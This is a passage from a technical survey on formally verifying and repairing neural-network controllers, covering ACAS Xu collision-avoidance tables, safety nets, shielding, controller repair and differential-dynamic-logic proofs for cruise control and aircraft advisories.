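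*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, reports how much memory the tables need. The raw scores fill hundreds of gigabytes. Even with about 180 times fewer entries, the horizontal table exceeds 2 GB, and an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to hold the system. A current flight management computer has only 512 MB.

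The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues verified were built to compress the horizontal table, with one network for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of separation. Together they take up 2.4 MB (Jia and Rinard, 2021, *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*), but they only approximate the table. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient for a network.

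### Proving agreement box by box

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed keeping the networks and adding a safety net, a small extract of the original table for the situations in which a network might be wrong.

The grid values of the table divide the space of inputs into boxes, with a table entry at every corner. For each box *B*, a verifier tries to prove that

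N(*B*) ⊆ T(*B*),

where N(*B*) is the set of advisories that the network gives anywhere in the box, and T(*B*) is the set of advisories at its corners. If every corner has "strong left", the network must output "strong left" throughout the box. This was the situation in 87% of the boxes, where the corners all agreed. In the others the condition is looser. If the table switches from "strong left" to "strong right" within a box, the network may choose either turn at any point inside it.

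To keep the number of boxes manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. This left 304,000 boxes. Allowing both speeds to vary would have multiplied the number by 121, to about 37 million. They argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case.

DeepPoly, a fast tool that computes bounds on a network's outputs, ran first and took about 15 minutes per set of networks. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then checked the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided, which took another 48 to 63 hours. Every box that still had no proof went into the safety net with its table entries. At run time, a check module uses the table entries if the current state is in one of the stored boxes, and otherwise calls the network. The combined system therefore satisfies the condition everywhere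 in the region that the boxes cover, including between the grid points.

The two best kinds of network gave the same advisory as the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of its entries. However, at distances above 10,000 feet, about 95% of the table's entries are "clear of conflict", so a program that always gave that answer would score equally well there. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested five of the 45 older networks and found that they matched the table in 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" states, but in only 57% to 70% of the states that call for a turn. Some of this gap may come from differences between that table and the early prototype from which the networks had learned. Even so, the errors occur mostly where a wrong turn could cause a collision, so the safety net is needed even when the average is high.

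### Testing every entry

Christensen and colleagues build their safety nets without a verifier, by running the network on every entry in the table and storing each one that it gets wrong. In flight, the system first rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point, so the network only receives inputs that the engineers have tested.

With rounding, a complete check is fast. Jia and Rinard checked all 860,672 grid points of a horizontal table in 0.4 seconds for a small network and 0.9 seconds for a larger one, whereas a conventional verifier took 171 seconds to check a single property of the larger network without rounding. Engineers can also test the actual flight software this way, so the result does not depend on an idealised model of the computer's arithmetic. But the method works only for networks with few inputs. Even a 20-pixel picture with 256 brightness levels per pixel has about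 10⁴⁸ possible values, too many to check.

The safety net corrects every error, which is why Christensen and colleagues see the design as a good fit for European certification objectives. It also means that the choice of network affects only the size of the system. They compared 120 networks, varying the number and width of the layers, the activation function and the form of the output, and trained each five times. They used the whole table for both training and testing because the aim was to memorise it.

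Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best, and ReLU led to fewer errors than two newer activation functions. Training the networks to output only the best advisory instead of all the scores also helped. For the smaller networks, this reduced the number of errors at least tenfold. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they had tested only one network shape.

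The final systems reproduce HCAS and VCAS, two open-source research versions of the horizontal and vertical tables. HCAS has 40 subsystems with 53,792 states each, and VCAS has nine with 4,053,465 states each.

| System | States in the table | Correct without the safety net | Networks | Stored entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS (horizontal) | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
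| VCAS (vertical) | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Stored exceptions account for almost all of the vertical system's size. Its networks are wrong in 2.23% of states, which is about 90,400 per subsystem or 813,000 in all. At roughly 280 bytes per stored entry, that comes to 217 MiB, close to the reported figure. Most of each entry is overhead from the search structure, since the four coordinates and the advisory need only 17 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

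They compare these sizes with the 4 GiB of ACAS X and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But the 4 GiB figure is for the full system, not for the research tables that the networks reproduce. Since the final networks output only an advisory, a fairer comparison is with a plain list of advisories in grid order. At one byte per state, that list would take up 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, so both safety nets are larger than the lists they are supposed to compress. Packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the VCAS list to 17 MiB, less than even the estimate for the compact format.

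The study therefore shows that the construction works, but not yet that it saves memory. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the sizes as estimates for a certified system. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second and covers distances only up to 56,000 feet, whereas the standard requires about 85,000 feet for head-on encounters. A comparable grid covering the full range of conditions would have about 130 million states per subsystem for ACAS Xa and 1.2 billion for ACAS Xu. If the vertical networks still made errors in 2.23% of states, nine subsystems of the ACAS Xa size would need 26 million stored entries. These would take up about 7 GB in the present format and 440 MB in the compact one.

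### Between the grid points

Testing every entry guarantees agreement only at the grid points. Between those points, the original tables interpolate the scores. Suppose two neighbouring distances have the following scores, where higher is better.

| Distance | Clear of conflict | Weak left |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 feet | 10 | 8 |
| 40,000 feet | 2 | 9 |

As the intruder approaches from 48,000 feet, the interpolated score for "clear of conflict" falls and the score for "weak left" rises. The scores are equal two ninths of the way to the next grid point, so the original system would switch to "weak left" at about 46,200 feet. A system that rounds to the nearest grid point would switch at 44,000 feet. Between those distances, the two systems give different advice, although both match the table at every grid point.

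The practical loss may be small, since Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which rounding still gave effective advice. The boxes used by Damour and colleagues cover the space between grid points, but they don't reproduce the interpolation either, because the network is allowed to give any advisory found at a corner of the box.

### Exact compression without a network

Boniol and colleagues show that binary decision diagrams can compress the ACAS Xu tables exactly, without a network. These diagrams are a data structure common in hardware design and formal verification. A diagram represents a state as a string of bits and tests one bit at a time until it reaches an answer. It merges branches that would continue in the same way.

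Suppose a table lists eight distances, numbered 000 to 111 in binary, with "turn" for the first four and "clear" for the others. The first bit determines the answer, so one test of that bit replaces all eight entries. Collision avoidance suits this method because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory.

ACAS Xu has five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table has almost 90 million states, and Boniol and colleagues encoded each state in 30 bits. They numbered the grid values so that neighbouring values differ in only one bit, which makes branches more likely to merge. The diagram's size also depends on the order in which it tests the bits. To compute "*y* and (*x* or *z*)", a diagram needs three nodes if it tests *y*, then *x*, then *z*, but four if it tests *x* first and then *y*. For one of the tables, a standard reordering algorithm cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes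 to 483,638. A program then turned each diagram into C code, and the researchers checked the code against every entry in the table.

Each original table takes up 944 MB, while the diagrams take up between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. The diagrams are smaller partly because they leave out the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a table without scores would need about 94 MB, which is still more than 30 times the size of the largest diagram.

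| Compressed version | States covered | Total size | Bytes per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS networks and safety net | 2.15 million | 4.76 MiB | 2.3 |
| VCAS networks and safety net | 36.5 million | 222.83 MiB | 6.4 |
| The same in the compact format (estimate) | 36.5 million | 20 MiB | 0.6 |
| Five decision diagrams for ACAS Xu | 449 million | 11.9 MB | 0.03 |

This comparison favours the diagrams somewhat, because the ACAS Xu tables have finer grids and therefore more repetition to exploit. A doctoral thesis that Boniol and colleagues cite provides a closer comparison. Its networks and safety net for one ACAS Xu table took up about 65 MB, even with one input fixed. The diagrams are also faster. On a small embedded board, a diagram took 7 microseconds on average and a network without a safety net took 514, although both are fast enough for a system that acts once a second.

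The diagrams do not contain the scores that ACAS Xu combines across intruders to choose an advisory when several are nearby. Adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. A network trained on the scores can approximate them, but the networks of Christensen and colleagues also leave them out. For a single intruder, the diagrams are the better choice on present evidence because they are exact and smaller and need no training. Nobody has yet shown which method would be better for several intruders.

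With an exact diagram, engineers can also check the reference table. Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten safety properties that Katz and colleagues had formulated for the networks fail in at least one of the tables, so matching a table does not prove that a network is safe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) had already reported a problem with the early networks in closed loop.

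### Shielding only where verification fails

For most networks, engineers have no table of required answers to check against, but they may still have a specification and a shield. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) combine these in much the same way as a safety net. They prove that the network is correct on as many inputs as possible and use the shield for the rest.

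They wanted to save computing time. In Particle World, a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent moves among obstacles, the shield overrode only 5% to 11% of the actions but had to check all of them, which made the agent 31 to 40 times slower. Removing the shield would not have been safe. The five best agents, chosen from more than 250, had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs for which each would behave unsafely.

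The method has five steps:

1. A sampling program splits the space of inputs into regions. It provisionally marks a region as safe if none of its samples violates the specification.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the network is correct throughout each of these regions. If it finds a counterexample, it marks the region as unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 of them in Particle World, into a smaller number of larger ones.
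4. A solver rewrites the merged regions as a short logical formula, which may be quicker to check.
5. While the agent is running, the system activates the shield only if the current input lies in an unsafe region.

Merging may add some safe inputs to the unsafe regions. The only effect is that the shield runs more often, which takes time but does not weaken the guarantee. The fourth step slowed the system slightly, so Corsi and colleagues left it out of their main measurements. They tested five agents in Particle World and five in Mapless Navigation, where a robot has to reach a target in an unknown arena using only its own sensors.

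| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with the shield active | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Running time with the shield always on, relative to none | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Running time with the guided shield, relative to none | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Reduction in running time | 41–65% | 21–71% |
| Formal proof for the safe regions | Yes | No |

Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step for Mapless Navigation (last row) to save time, so the largest savings come with only a probabilistic guarantee, based on sampling. In Particle World, where the proof is complete, verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors, and the agents still ran at least 13 times slower than without a shield.

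Checking which region an input belongs to also takes time. For one robot, the shield was active in only 1.3% of steps. If the shield were the only source of delay, the running time would have dropped from 4.5 times the unshielded value to about 1.05 times. It dropped only to 1.6 times, and the region check probably accounts for most of the difference.

The guarantee also depends on what the verifier proves in the safe regions. If the verifier checked only the next move, it would let the vehicle approaching the wall accelerate to speed 3 at a distance of six cells, after which no shield could keep it from hitting the wall. The proof for each region must therefore cover the same long-term condition that the shield enforces.

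### Repairing the controller

Engineers can change a network until it passes verification, instead of overriding it at run time. Retraining is the obvious way to do this, but it may introduce new errors elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only selected actions.

ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take the same action throughout each cell. Kresse and colleagues use a type that engineers can train like an ordinary network but consists mainly of small logic tables. The method starts with reachability analysis. If a box of reachable states touches the unsafe set, or if every path from it leads there, the method searches for a different action. If no action helps, it goes back one step and searches for an action that is safe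 for one step longer.

In the example of the vehicle and the wall, ReachECO has to go back two steps from the last state before the crash to find a repair. If the controller accelerates at (6,2), where the distance is 6 and the speed is 2, and then brakes as hard as it can, the vehicle passes through (3,3) and (1,2) and then crashes. Every action at (1,2) leads to a crash, so ReachECO returns to (3,3), where braking only leads to (1,2) again. It then returns to (6,2) and finds that keeping the speed at 2 leads to (4,2), from which the vehicle can stop in time. The repair therefore changes the action at (6,2).

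Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. ReachECO therefore collects all the requirements and uses a constraint solver to find one action per cell that satisfies them, favoring controllers close to the original. It then reruns the reachability analysis, starting at the first step the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method certifies is safe for the period analysed, or forever if the reachable set stops growing. They also prove that the method always finishes, though it may return "unknown". If the search covers every available action and a suitable controller exists within the verifier's approximation, the method will find one.

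In a cruise-control task, a car had to avoid hitting a vehicle travelling ahead of it at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and certified them for unlimited time. When it was given only the rule that collisions are forbidden, this took 19 seconds on average and changed the controllers' behaviour in 12.6% of cases. When it was also given a formula for the states in which a collision is inevitable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. Repair also improved driving performance, raising the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

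Retraining was slower and changed more of the network's behaviour. With the same formula, a loop of verification and retraining took 25 seconds for these controllers and changed 97% of their behaviour. A similar loop for ordinary ReLU networks took about half an hour and changed 48%. Another method added a local patch to a ReLU network and changed only 1.2% of its behaviour, but the verifier that Kresse and colleagues used could not process the patched network, so its safety remained unproven.

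In a simulated driving task, a controller had completed 1,000 test runs without a violation, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. This violation may have been real but rare, or it may have come from the verifier's approximation. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. In a docking task, repairing the least safe of three controllers required changing 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000.

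The finished repair resembles a safety net. A small circuit recognises the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output, leaving the output unchanged elsewhere. Unlike the aircraft systems, it needs no reference table, because the corrections come from predicted collisions instead of disagreements with required advice. It also avoids the overhead of running a shield, but the proof applies only to the repaired controller, so engineers would have to verify it again after any further training.

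All three tasks involve few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the main challenge. Their reachability calculations are also specific to each task. For a conventional network that takes camera images as input, engineers would first need a way to divide the possible images into a manageable number of cells.

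## Proving one network safe with a specification taken from a control policy

A safety net needs a reference table, and ReachECO needs a controller that acts the same way throughout each cell. Engineers who have neither may still have a proven rule about which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method that turns such a rule into a property that a network verifier can check. The verifier examines only single decisions, but the resulting safety guarantee covers the whole system with no time limit.

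The method has four steps:

1. Engineers write a control envelope, a policy that leaves a choice of actions in each state, and prove that every allowed choice keeps the system safe for ever.
2. A technique called ModelPlex derives a formula from the envelope that is true only of actions the envelope allows.
3. A network verifier proves that the network's output satisfies this formula in every state that matters.
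4. A theorem then transfers the safety proof from the envelope to the network.

### A control envelope for the cruise controller

Teuber and colleagues write envelopes in differential dynamic logic, or dL. This logic describes systems in which software makes decisions at certain moments and physical quantities change continuously in between. Its programs consist of a few kinds of step:

- *x* := *e* gives *x* the value *e*, and *x* := ∗ gives it an arbitrary value.
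- ?*Q* lets a run continue only if *Q* is true.
- *x*′ = *f*(*x*) & *Q* lets *x* follow a differential equation while *Q* holds.
- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs one of them, and α∗ repeats α any number of times.

The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α.

In the cruise-control example, the car ahead drives at constant speed. Let *p* be the gap and *v* the closing speed, meaning how much faster the rear car is going. The rear car can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at up to *B*, and its controller makes a decision at least every *T* seconds. The safety claim is

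start → [(controller; *t* := 0; *p*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*, *t*′ = 1 & *t* ≤ *T*)∗] *p* > 0.

Because the star allows any number of repetitions, the claim covers trips of any length.

The envelope takes the place of "controller" in this formula. It always allows full braking. To find out when it can allow another acceleration *a*, suppose the car keeps to *a* for a whole period *T*. It uses up *vT* + *aT*²/2 of the gap, and its closing speed becomes *v* + *aT*. Full braking then needs another (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*B*) to bring the closing speed down to zero. The envelope therefore allows *a* only if

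*p* > *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*B*).

Suppose the closing speed is 10 m/s, *A* = 2 m/s², *B* = 5 m/s² and *T* = 0.5 s. If the car accelerates fully for half a second, it closes 5.25 m of the gap and reaches a closing speed of 11 m/s. Braking then takes another 12.1 m, so the car needs a gap of more than 17.35 m to accelerate fully.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. Here the invariant is *p* > 0 and *p* ≥ *v*²/(2*B*), which means that full braking can still prevent a collision. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 10 m. Engineers prove that the invariant holds at the start, that it survives every allowed action followed by up to *T* seconds of motion, and that it rules out a collision. KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for dL, checks every step. The invariant has the same role as a shield's winning region, but it applies to continuous quantities, and the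 proof leaves *A*, *B* and *T* as symbols.

A formal proof also reveals cases that are easy to overlook. Suppose the gap is 16 cm, the closing speed is 1 m/s and the car brakes at 3 m/s². At the end of a half-second period, the calculated gap is 3.5 cm and growing, which satisfies the condition above. But the car needs 16.7 cm to match the speed of the car ahead, so the two collide after about 0.27 seconds. To exclude such cases, the envelope also requires *v*² < 2*bp* if braking at rate *b* would bring the closing speed to zero within the period.

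### From the envelope to a property of the network

ModelPlex uses the proof rules of dL to derive a monitor formula from the envelope. The formula relates the old values of the variables to the new ones, and it is true only for changes that the envelope allows. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes three uses for it. A runtime monitor or a shield can check each action against the formula while the system runs. VerSAILLE proves in advance that the network never violates the formula, so the system doesn't need a monitor or a shield.

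The property for the verifier is

invariant(*p*, *v*) → monitor(*p*, *v*, *a*), where *a* is the network's output for *p* and *v*.

The network may do anything in states outside the invariant, since the car never enters them. Inside it, the permitted actions depend on the gap. With the numbers above and a closing speed of 10 m/s, they are:

| Gap | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 10 m | Full braking only |
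| 12 m | Braking at 2.85 m/s² or more |
| 16 m | Any braking, or acceleration up to 0.87 m/s² |
| More than 17.35 m | Any acceleration up to the maximum of 2 m/s² |

The network must not choose full acceleration when the gap is between 10 m and 17.35 m. The verifier checks this for every gap and every speed in the chosen range. A counterexample would be a state inside the invariant where the network's action violates the monitor formula.

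Engineers can also limit the check to the range of values on which they trained the network. The guarantee then holds only while the system stays within that range.

### Why the network inherits the proof

The soundness theorem of Teuber and colleagues starts from a proven envelope with monitor formula *M* and invariant *I*. Let *g* be the network, and suppose a sound verifier shows that no input to *g* satisfies "*I* and not *M*". Then, if

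start → [(envelope; motion)∗] safe

is true, so is

start → [(*g*; motion)∗] safe.

The second formula requires a description of the network as a dL program. Teuber and colleagues use a program they call a nondeterministic mirror, which assigns arbitrary outputs and then discards every run in which those outputs differ from the network's. Nobody has to reason about this program by hand.

The proof is by induction, as for Simplex and shields. The verifier has shown that in every state in *I* the network's action satisfies *M*. The envelope therefore allows that action, and every action the envelope allows leads back into *I*.

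The method needs no closed-loop analysis of the network because the envelope proof already covers the car's motion under every permitted action, including actions this network never takes. The verifier only has to check single decisions, which is an open-loop problem. After retraining the network, engineers have to repeat only the verifier's check.

Closed-loop reachability analysis needs no envelope, but its guarantees usually cover only a fixed number of steps. Two methods from 2026 still have this limit. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues) combines forward and backward analysis. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett) adapts the technique of the fastest open-loop verifiers to closed loops, because existing tools could not handle the networks and dynamics of autonomous machines.

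Teuber and colleagues compared VerSAILLE with four closed-loop tools on a cruise-control network. They gave the other tools only 0.009% of the states. Three reached no result, and the fourth took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of operation. VerSAILLE took 124 seconds to prove safety for the whole range of states and for unlimited time. The comparison leaves out the work of proving the envelope, which the closed-loop tools don't require.

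### Handling nonlinear formulas

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the cruise formula contains *v*². It also combines several cases with "and" and "or", and verifiers need a simpler form. Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, which breaks a nonlinear problem into linear ones that an existing verifier can solve.

Mosaic first adds straight-line approximations of the curved conditions. If *B* = 5, for example, the line 2*v* − 10 touches the curve *v*²/10 at *v* = 10 and lies below it everywhere else. Using the line in the invariant is sound because it only adds states to the check. At 20 m/s, the true invariant requires a gap of 40 m but the line requires only 30 m, so the check includes a gap of 35 m. A car in that state would crash even with full braking. If the network doesn't brake fully there, the verifier reports a counterexample, but it is spurious because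 a car that starts inside the true invariant never gets into that state.

Mosaic next divides the input space into non-overlapping tiles and collects all the forbidden outputs for each tile into one query. If three tiles have seven forbidden combinations of inputs and outputs between them, Mosaic produces three queries. A simple expansion would produce seven and analyse the network on the same tile several times.

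An existing verifier, nnenum, then checks each query. If it finds a counterexample, it returns a whole region of inputs in which every ReLU stays in one state, so the network is linear there. Mosaic replaces the network with this linear function and uses a general solver to check whether the region violates the original nonlinear formula. Mosaic keeps the regions that do and discards the rest as spurious. The solver's problem has only as many variables as the network has inputs, which is two for the cruise controller, however large the network is.

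Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for ReLU networks and polynomial formulas over a bounded range, so in this setting it reports a network as unsafe exactly when a real counterexample exists.

For the largest aircraft query below, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, where simple expansion could produce up to 39 trillion. That upper bound is based only on the "and", "or" and "not" structure of the formula. Most of the 39 trillion combinations are arithmetically contradictory, and by Mosaic's own count about 67,000 are not. Mosaic therefore reduces the number of verifier runs by a factor of three or four. It avoids more work by never having to generate and reject the other combinations.

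On the cruise task, Teuber and colleagues first trained a network with four layers of 64 ReLUs. Their tool found that the network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs and showed that some of these actions led to crashes. They then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds, the tool proved the network safe except at gaps below 0.08 and closing speeds of up to 2, where an emergency brake could take over. Six general-purpose solvers failed to settle the same question for either version of the network.

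They also trained a network to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The wind in the tests was uniformly random, and the dangerous sequences of gusts almost never occurred.

### Collision avoidance in level flight

For their largest study, Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved in dL for the vertical version of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system whose tables the previous section described. According to Teuber and colleagues, that earlier work also showed that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe.

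The safety theorem of Jeannin and colleagues, as *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) presents it, has the form

(init ∧ *L*) → [((advisory; ?*L* ∪ skip); acceleration; motion)∗] no collision.

The formula *L* describes the states in which an advisory is safe to follow without any further advisory. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies *L* or keeps the old one. The aircraft then accelerates and moves. The proof makes assumptions about the pilot, such as a reaction time.

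The networks came from Julian and colleagues, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, 270 in all, and outputs one of nine vertical advisories. Teuber and colleagues analysed encounters in which the other aircraft, the intruder, flies level. These encounters covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second for the aircraft receiving the advisories, and times to a possible near-collision of 6 to 40 seconds. A near-collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

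| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
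| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the aircraft is already climbing under an earlier advisory when the network issues a new one to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Six seconds later the two aircraft have a near-collision that a different advisory would have avoided. Finding the first counterexample took between 2 and 83 minutes, and listing all the others took the remaining hours.

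The number of regions does not measure risk. A region is a piece of the input space where the network is linear, so it may be tiny, and nobody has estimated how often real flights would enter one. A later advisory might also correct one that violates *L*, although this did not always happen in the encounters that Teuber and colleagues simulated.

The two "safe" results are also limited in scope. Like Jeannin and colleagues, Teuber and colleagues ignored the advisory "clear of conflict", so they proved only that the networks' other advisories are safe. A network that always output "clear of conflict" would pass this check. The table also has no row for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", so the study doesn't cover the first alert of an encounter. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for the two safe networks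 as well.

These networks, with 270 ReLUs, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues verified. Verifiers of image classifiers handle far larger networks, but they check only small changes to particular pictures, while VerSAILLE requires a proof over the full range of inputs.

### Highway driving with cars that brake

As with a shield, the guarantee depends on the model of the surroundings. The cruise envelope assumes that the car ahead never changes speed, but a real driver may brake hard. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero and any gap satisfies the invariant, even one too short to prevent a collision if the car ahead brakes.

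Prebet and colleagues proved an envelope for a single highway lane in which the other car may brake or accelerate at any time. The envelope assumes only the rear car's guaranteed braking power, which may be weaker than the front car's maximum. The invariant requires that both cars could brake to a standstill without touching. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s, the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 5 m/s² or more, and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car needs up to 90 m to stop and the front car as little as 56.25 m, so the gap between them must exceed 33.75 m. The extra distance for accelerating until the next decision is the same as in the cruise example.

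The researchers applied the envelope to networks that choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. The first network had 14,917 counterexample regions. In 1,000 simulated runs where the front car made an emergency stop, the network's car crashed 996 times, although braking from the starting state would have prevented a crash in every run. A monitor and a shield based on the same formula each reduced the number of crashes to zero, so the envelope is useful even for a network that fails verification.

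Prebet and colleagues trained the second network with surrounding cars that braked suddenly more often. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car, but verification found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations started from one state in each region produced 4,852 crashes with normal traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car.

Some of these crashes exposed problems in the simulator. In 221 cases the car crashed even with full braking, which the envelope proof rules out. The simulator's time steps were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer ones. The simulator's standard "brake" command also didn't match the written specification. It lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues trusted the specification and changed the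 command, but they point out that a project without a written specification would have no clear way to decide which was wrong.

Neither highway network passed, and Teuber and colleagues had already said that the main obstacle to further case studies was the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time. A network with a few bad regions can still perform well on average, so ordinary training does little to remove them.

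The envelope also takes expert work. Engineers can sometimes reuse one from the literature or generate one with the CESAR tool, but someone still has to maintain the proof. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports that earlier proofs for a driving model relied on features that newer releases of KeYmaera X no longer include. The researchers had to redo the proofs from scratch before combining them with runtime monitoring for Autoware, an open-source driving system.

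### Joining the two proofs in a proof assistant

VerSAILLE combines a proof in KeYmaera X with a result from a network verifier, but no program checks that the two fit together. A tool called Vehicle automates this kind of connection. Its first version, described in *Vehicle* (2022), linked the verifier Marabou to the proof assistant Agda and verified a car controller with more than 20,000 nodes, far more than 270 ReLUs. However, the controller had only two inputs and its specification was linear.

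Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, describe the example in detail. A car drives along a straight road six metres wide in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 m. The network receives the current reading *x* and the previous reading *y*, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change of velocity *c*. It must satisfy

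|*c* + 2*x* − *y*| < 1.25 whenever |*x*| ≤ 3.25 and |*y*| ≤ 3.25.

This condition keeps the car on the road. If the wind stayed constant and the sensor were exact, the car would repeat its last movement, *x* − *y*, plus the correction *c*, and end up at *c* + 2*x* − *y*. Sensor errors can change this position by up to 0.75 m, because *x* counts twice and *y* once, and the wind can add another 1 m. The car therefore stays less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m from the centre, still on the road. The next sensor reading is then below 3.25 m, so the condition applies again at the next step. By induction, as in VerSAILLE, a property of single decisions guarantees that the car stays on the road for the whole journey.

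The specification is in metres, but the network's inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so 3.25 m becomes 0.90625. Engineers would normally write separate versions of the specification for training, the verifier and the proof assistant, and could easily make a mistake in one of them. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call this difficulty the embedding gap. In Vehicle, the user writes the specification once, in metres, and the tool translates it into all three forms. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

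The proof assistant, Agda, treats the controller as an unknown function and accepts Vehicle's result that it has the required property, without checking the network itself. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. But an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's export to Agda could still lead to a false theorem. Like most verifiers, Vehicle also assumes exact arithmetic.

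*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle, which already supported Agda, to the proof assistants Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Its main new example is a simulated device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network chooses each dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The drug concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

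The concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then declines. If the doses are far enough apart, all earlier doses are already declining when the next one arrives. The total can then never exceed the present concentration plus the peak of the new dose. It is therefore enough to prove, for each decision, that

present concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

Marabou proved this for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines showed that the condition prevents an overdose at any later time. The Rocq proof holds for any patient whose body absorbs and eliminates the drug at two different positive rates. Marabou's result, however, applies only to the rates the researchers entered. The model also treats the body as a single compartment of blood.

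The theorem rules out overdoses but does not address whether the treatment works. A network that gave every patient a negligible dose would also meet the specification. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues built the network to show that some network can meet the specification, and trained it on that specification. The result is therefore no evidence that the device would treat an infection.

Vehicle cannot yet replace the hand-made connection in VerSAILLE, because Marabou accepts only linear conditions and the cruise and aircraft formulas are nonlinear. Users can already write nonlinear specifications in Vehicle's language, but according to Daggitt and colleagues, the solvers that could check them do not yet support VNN-LIB 2.0, the standard input format that Vehicle needs. Daggitt and colleagues plan to have network verifiers produce proofs that the proof assistant can check, so that users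 would no longer have to trust the verifier.

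## Verifying and explaining a rule-based copy of the network

Engineers can train a decision tree or a short program to imitate a network, then prove properties of this rule-based copy instead of the network itself. As with the cruise controller's decision tree, the proof applies to the machine only while the copy controls it.

### How VIPER extracts a decision tree

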